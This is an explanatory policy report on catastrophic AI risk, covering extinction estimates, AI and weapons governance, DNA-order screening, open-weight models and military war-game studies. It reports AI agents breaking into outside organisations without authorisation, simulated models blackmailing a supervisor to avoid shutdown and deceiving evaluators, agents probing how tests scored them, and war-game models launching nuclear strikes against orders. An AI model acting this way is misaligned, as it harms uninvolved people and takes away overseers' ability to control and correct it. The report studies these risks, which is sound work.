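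All these answers predate the events of summer 2026. In October 2026, a poll by the news site Cybernews found that 30% of AI researchers thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll had only 103 respondents, and "major risk" could mean many things.

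Individual researchers have given much higher figures this year. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time frame, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. These people know the systems well, but journalists do not choose whom to quote at random. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could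 Kill Humans*).

### What the 2026 incidents add

Until this year, most evidence of AI systems evading control came from staged tests. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail a fictional supervisor who was about to shut them down. In July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that 700 OpenAI agents were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

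The incidents show that current agents will sometimes complete a task by doing things nobody authorised to people who never agreed to be involved, and that a developer may be slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. This delay is the most worrying part for anyone who fears loss of control, because people cannot stop a system if they do not know what it is doing.

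There is little sign that the agents were seeking power. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the episode and thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. OpenAI also contained the agents once it knew of the episode.

None of this shows that AI could kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily cause extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed global institutions would need another way to kill the survivors. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests that a much more capable AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in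 microbiology, replies that such work usually fails if a single step is wrong (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

The incidents are better evidence about permanent disempowerment than about extinction, since an AI system would not need to kill everyone to take control away from people. But they support only the early steps of the disempowerment scenario.

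### Can anyone put a number on it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, concluded in 2024 that the published probabilities of extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster needs either a record of similar cases, such as the millions of car crashes that insurers use to estimate risk, or a well-tested theory, such as the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. They argued that forecasters of AI extinction have neither. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

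Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills 5 billion people. They accept that its probability can't be calculated from past frequency, because no such event has happened, but argue that near-misses, statistical models and trends can still inform an estimate. Governments already spend heavily to prevent nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened either. However, that danger is better understood than the danger from AI, because nuclear weapons exist and physicists know their effects. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use.

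Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not base a policy on whether the risk is 5% or 10%. That does not mean it should treat the risk as zero, because an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high. A government does not need an exact figure to adopt a measure that makes sense whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make their fuller case in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In their account, researchers first invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then slowly learn to use them. Laboratory progress speeds up only the first step. Factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.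 Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, partly because regulation already slows adoption there.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do great damage only if it has access to money, machines or weapons, and that companies have commercial reasons not to give unreliable software that access. If this is right, governments will have time to use ordinary tools such as audits, liability and safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to failures and attacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because they think this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences.

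The economic part of the argument is strong, but it is only about how fast customers will adopt AI. Slow adoption protects people only from systems that stay where their owners put them, because a system that escapes control can harm people who never adopted it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, which had not adopted them.

Ordinary regulation may also be slower than the market. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that, once AI could do 90% of office-type jobs, it would take less than ten years to be doing half of them, and a 25% chance that it would take less than three. The personal computer took about twenty years to spread, but he notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. Ten years is not long for diplomacy; talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013 and have not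 yet produced a treaty.

AI development may be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR reported on 5 November 2026 that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. If it is correct, there would be less time between the first warning signs and a much more capable system, though faster research inside one company does not prove that AI will spread faster outside it.

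Narayanan and Kapoor agree with those who fear extinction that governments should fund research on AI risks and collect better information about failures. The two sides disagree about whether to halt development or restrict who may have powerful models.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to workers' rights. TVW reports a related fear that rules written with doomsday in mind could favour large companies over smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the biggest danger is that a few companies or governments will control AI, and through it the information people receive.

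Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not later choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

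The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction makes them worry less about present harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding from the experiment with headlines leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and an experiment with headlines cannot show how they divide them. The critics' claim about institutions may therefore still be true, though nobody seems to have tested it as carefully.

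Some evidence suggests that people can worry about both present harms and extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. The EU's AI Act covers discrimination in hiring as well as loss of control, so one law can deal with both. Whether regulation favors large companies depends on how legislators write the rules. California and New York, for instance, apply their heaviest duties only to the biggest developers.

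### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Governments routinely decide how much to spend on saving lives. American agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher one. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million.

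Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost under $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with cautious assumptions, they value the American lives saved at $646 billion. The argument does not depend on concern for future generations, since about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. But Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend the 0.1-point estimate fully, and that estimate combines all three dangers.

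For a simpler example that considers only AI, suppose a policy cuts the risk of AI killing all 340 million US residents by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. That would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the policy is worth about $4.8 trillion. If the actual reduction in risk is a hundred times smaller, so is the policy's value, at about $48 billion.

| Cut in the risk | Expected deaths prevented | Value | Value per resident |
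|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion | $14,200 |
| 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) | 3,400 | $48 billion | $142 |

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance, which passes the test in both rows. To break even, it would have to prevent about 700 expected deaths, which means cutting the risk by roughly 1 in 480,000. If the benefit came only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year, the highest rate Shulman and Thornley use, would halve both values, but the spending would still pass. A halt in AI development that cost the economy $300 billion, about 1% of a year's output, would pass easily in the first row but fail badly in the second.

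The larger value is also less believable. It requires a family of four to be willing to pay $56,800 for the 0.1-point cut, which many families could not afford. Agencies base the value of a statistical life on much smaller risks, which people can afford to pay to reduce, so scaling it up to trillions of dollars probably overstates what Americans would pay. The $142 in the second row is closer to the choices the method was designed for.

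The main weakness of such calculations is that nobody knows how to measure how much a policy would reduce the risk. A research programme might reduce it by 1 in 1,000, by 1 in 100,000 or not at all. Some policies could even increase it, for example by slowing careful companies while careless ones elsewhere catch up. This is less of a problem for safety research and incident reporting, which cost little and would help people find out how large the risk is. Safety research also has wider support among AI researchers than slowing development does. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research, while 34% wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years and 34% wanted it to develop faster.

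## How do governments control the use of AI to develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons?

Treaties ban all biological and chemical weapons, including those designed with AI. It is harder to stop people who ignore the bans, and governments leave much of that work to AI companies, which largely decide for themselves how to test their models and when to add safeguards. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA, but only for people and institutions that receive federal research money.

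Officials worry most about biological weapons because a pathogen can spread from person to person, which would let a small group do damage far out of proportion to its resources. A chemical weapon harms people near where it is released, and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. General-purpose AI models could guide untrained people, while specialised design tools could help trained scientists make organisms or molecules that do not exist in nature.

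| Control | Who must do what | Binding? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons treaties | States must not make the weapons and must prohibit others on their territory from making them | Yes, for member states | Nobody inspects for biological weapons |
| State and EU rules on AI developers | Developers must assess the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon | Yes, in California, New York and the EU | Developers choose most of the tests |
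| US government testing | Developers give models to federal testers before release | No | The testers cannot block a release |
| Company thresholds | Developers add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability | Partly, where a law makes companies follow their own published policies | Companies write the thresholds and can change them |
| US screening of synthetic DNA | Recipients of federal life-science money must buy from suppliers that check orders and customers | Yes, as a condition of funding | Private buyers are exempt |

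### Treaties that ban a purpose

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose, a rule lawyers call the "general purpose criterion". Because of this rule, the drafters didn't have to predict every future weapon, and the bans apply whatever tools a state uses. A state that used AI to develop a new nerve agent for war would break the chemical treaty before producing any of it. Urbina's team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, by contrast, generated its toxic molecules to study the danger.

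The line between banned and permitted work is less clear in biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans "development" but does not mention research. Two governments could disagree about whether a set of computer designs counts as development, especially if the state that made them said it wanted to prepare vaccines.

Both treaties bind states, which must prohibit the weapons in their own laws. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, also requires every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An American who develops a pathogen for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, whether or not they used AI. None of these texts requires AI companies to check what their models can do.

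The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention differ most in enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants, but the biological convention has no equivalent. The Soviet Union joined that convention in 1975 and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

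Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a working group in 2022 that put verification back on the agenda. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, procedural deadlock kept the group from adopting a substantive report in 2025. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a new draft by the end of the group's August 2026 session. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned at the session that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

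The draft sets out what later talks on verification might cover and creates a body to follow science and technology, but it will not create inspectors even if it is adopted. The new body could still be useful. CBW Events reports that the working group's chair opened the August session by citing AI-designed viruses and warning that understanding of how to govern such work could fall behind. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, points to the OPCW's scientific board as a possible model because its 25 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives.

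Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the materials needed to make them. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material. AI might help a state with engineering problems, but the state would still need the material, and the plants that produce it are large and hard to hide.

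### What developers must test and report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all include help with CBRN weapons among the risks that developers must assess. None of them sets a test that every model must pass. Developers choose most of their own tests and decide how to interpret the results, so two companies could report the same ability differently.

The US government tests AI models only by agreement with their developers. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none,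 which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past them.

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that experts from several departments take part. Some of the work happens in classified settings. Such settings are especially important for nuclear weapons, because a company cannot judge whether its model has revealed a secret the company is not allowed to know. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has therefore helped Anthropic test its models.

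Government testing is a real improvement on companies testing their own models, but no one is required to act on the results. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the agreements and praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements or what it would do about a model that did badly. In May the White House was considering an order that would require approval before a model's release, which would have given the tests some binding effect.

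Rules for frontier models also miss most biological design tools. In 2026 Samuel King and colleagues reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke responded in *Science* that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, while "the governance to safely steer it does not" (quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*).

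King's team used the Evo family of models. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 computing operations, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Evo 2 isn't necessarily dangerous, since its developers chose to leave viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. But American law would not have stopped them from including those viruses.

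A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biological research calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable. It may therefore be easier to apply to a university laboratory that uses an AI design tool than to a company that builds one.

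### Thresholds that companies set

The largest AI companies have policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and the "Critical" level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's policy has two similar thresholds. The lower one covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one covers models that could help expert teams make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

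When a model reaches the lower level, the company is supposed to add protections before release. These usually include stronger security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Classifiers also block some legitimate questions from biologists, so setting a threshold too low needlessly hinders their work.

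Both companies have applied the lower level as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It is sensible to add safeguards once a company can no longer rule out that its model could help amateurs make bioweapons. The ratings show only that the companies had reached that point, though readers sometimes take them as proof that AI can give such help.

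These policies are no longer entirely voluntary, because California and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own policy. But the developer can still rewrite the policy. OpenAI's, for example, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition could therefore weaken the requirements just when several companies have built dangerous models.

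### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

The best public evidence on uplift comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the models' capabilities rather than the companies' safeguards.

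For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the one-person difference doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks or that it had no effect. Before the trial, the team had assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates it found, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

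Other results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI making success less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, these results suggest a small benefit for beginners and make a very large one unlikely.

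The models had done much better on written tasks. On a written test of practical virology, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Anthropic had also asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Writing a good plan is much easier than making an experiment work, and a beginner may not notice when a confident answer is wrong. Participants in both of Hong's groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

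These results are evidence against strong claims about what AI can already do. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) says that language models can now "provide meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". That may be true for a scientist who can spot the models' mistakes, but the trial gives little reason to believe it is true for a novice using 2025 models.

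The study is much weaker evidence about later models, because bad advice may have contributed to the beginners' failures. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND also found frequent incorrect advice when they went through the participants' conversations, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. AI companies improve accuracy with each new model, so later models might help beginners more, though perhaps not much with the manual skill that comes with practice. The participants also had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

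A trial with novices cannot measure the danger from people with expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological weapons failed. A group like that could get more from AI than an amateur, because its members could ask better questions and check the answers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Outsiders have not confirmed this in a laboratory, and a company's judgement about its own product is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic's concerns a newer model and more capable users.

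The study could also make an attack look easier than it would be, because Hong's team provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately. Someone who completed all five tasks would still be far from having a weapon. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, connect all the steps and avoid the police.

### Models that anyone can download

Company safeguards work best while the model stays on the company's servers. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. A user can then leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market would achieve little once thousands of people had a copy.

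Supporters of open-weight models argue that critics should measure how much a model adds to what people can already find in books, on the internet or in other models. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that most studies of the dangers of open models had not done this. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model, and let hospitals and small companies use AI without sending their data to a large company. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan goes further and encourages developers to release open models.

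OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology. The retrained version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", and only slightly better than existing open models. This is the right kind of test because it assumes that users will remove the safeguards. But if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without anyone having assessed the total increase.

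Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method offers less protection when a model can search the internet.

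Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap is still similar, people can now download models at least as capable as those in Hong's trial, and safeguards on a closed model delay unrestricted access to comparable capabilities by only months.

The evidence does not justify banning open weights altogether, because nobody has shown that existing models give novices much practical help. But governments have good reason to require the developers of the most capable open models to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's and have outside experts check the results. This has to happen before release, because a company can quickly fix a problem it finds in a closed model but cannot recall open weights.

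### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders can work whichever AI model a person used, because a digital design is harmless until someone makes it. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from companies. A company that screens compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

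Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids was voluntary in the United States for years. The government issued guidance in 2010, and the Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

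The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified.
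- Suppliers must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers and their software, whereas the previous system relied largely on companies vouching for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

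The largest gap is that the policy does not cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells to both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but is not required to. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worries that someone could avoid detection by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't apply abroad or to the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST has to do much of the work within months and may not get the funding its duties depend on.

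AI could weaken the screening of DNA orders. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most systems look for similarity to known threats. They become less reliable if AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. Microsoft researchers tested this on computers and reported in *Science* in 2025 that existing software missed many redesigned toxins. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Updates can therefore help a great deal if suppliers have to install them.

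Screening has some value even if not every supplier does it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with enough secrecy that a criminal cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A criminal who has to guess risks a visit from the FBI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may also spread, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. That pressure will be weaker while American companies without federal funding can buy from any supplier.

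Only Congress can close that gap nationally. A bill that Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a related bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in putting the burden on another industry, but the DNA suppliers would have to pay for screening themselves. They support it partly because, as Gammack explains, a supplier that skips screening can win the orders that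 careful ones turn away. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

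## Could military AI itself lead to a global catastrophe?

Military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, mainly by making a war between nuclear powers more likely or harder to stop. Autonomous drones could kill very large numbers of people, but they could not plausibly cause human extinction by themselves.

Researchers have proposed five ways military AI could lead to disaster: escalation too fast for people to stop, cheap weapons for mass killing, arms races in which armed forces skimp on testing, rulers who no longer need human soldiers, and a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) with access to weapons.

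*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years, a threshold both world wars passed without AI.

### Escalation faster than people can stop it

If two hostile armed forces let software detect and answer attacks to avoid the delay of a human decision, one system's mistake could start a war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous weapon patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. The other side's software detects real gunfire and responds, and the fighting spreads before leaders understand what is happening. If both states have nuclear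 weapons, one government may decide it must use them before it loses them.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe nearly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Most prices recovered the same day, and regulators then expanded the rules that pause trading when a share falls too fast, but nobody has the authority to pause fighting between two armies.

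For this to happen, both sides must either let software fire or have people approve whatever it proposes. Leaders must also fail to stop the fighting once they learn of it. The step from a border clash to nuclear war is the largest, and governments have often avoided it. India and China fought in the Himalayas in 2020, and India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes in 2025, all without using nuclear weapons. But people had hours or days to make the important decisions in those crises, and faster weapons could leave them less time.

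Autonomous weapons could also make such clashes more common. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government risks less public anger when it sends machines to fight, because fewer of its own soldiers die. The paper predicts more small conflicts between well-armed rivals, any of which could escalate. This argument holds even if autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

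### War games with language models

Some researchers worry about the advice AI will give commanders and have tested language models in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2024. Eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. The leaders could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack.

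Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five escalated by a statistically significant amount early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. These models are several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

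Neither experiment shows whether people would have behaved better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with language models by asking 214 national security experts to play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then giving the models the same decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth's team reported only that they could be more aggressive, and found considerable overall agreement with the humans. The models' decisions hardly changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that the models are poor stand-ins for a particular opponent.

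Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

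By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side at least threatened to use strategic nuclear weapons, the larger ones that countries aim at each other's homelands.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
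| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The column for tactical use counts every choice at that level or above. Some of the higher choices were threats, so the column may slightly overstate how often a model fired. The figures for all-out war come from only three cases. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level.

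No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### What a simulated crisis can show

Payne's results do not show how often a real crisis would turn nuclear, partly because his rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched everything on the same turn. A player could therefore win with an all-out strike before the other side retaliated, whereas fear of retaliation deters real governments.

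The scoring also helps explain why no model made concessions. In 1962 President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A player who made a similar concession in Payne's game would probably have lost territory. Payne did not test human players under the same rules, so nobody knows how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game.

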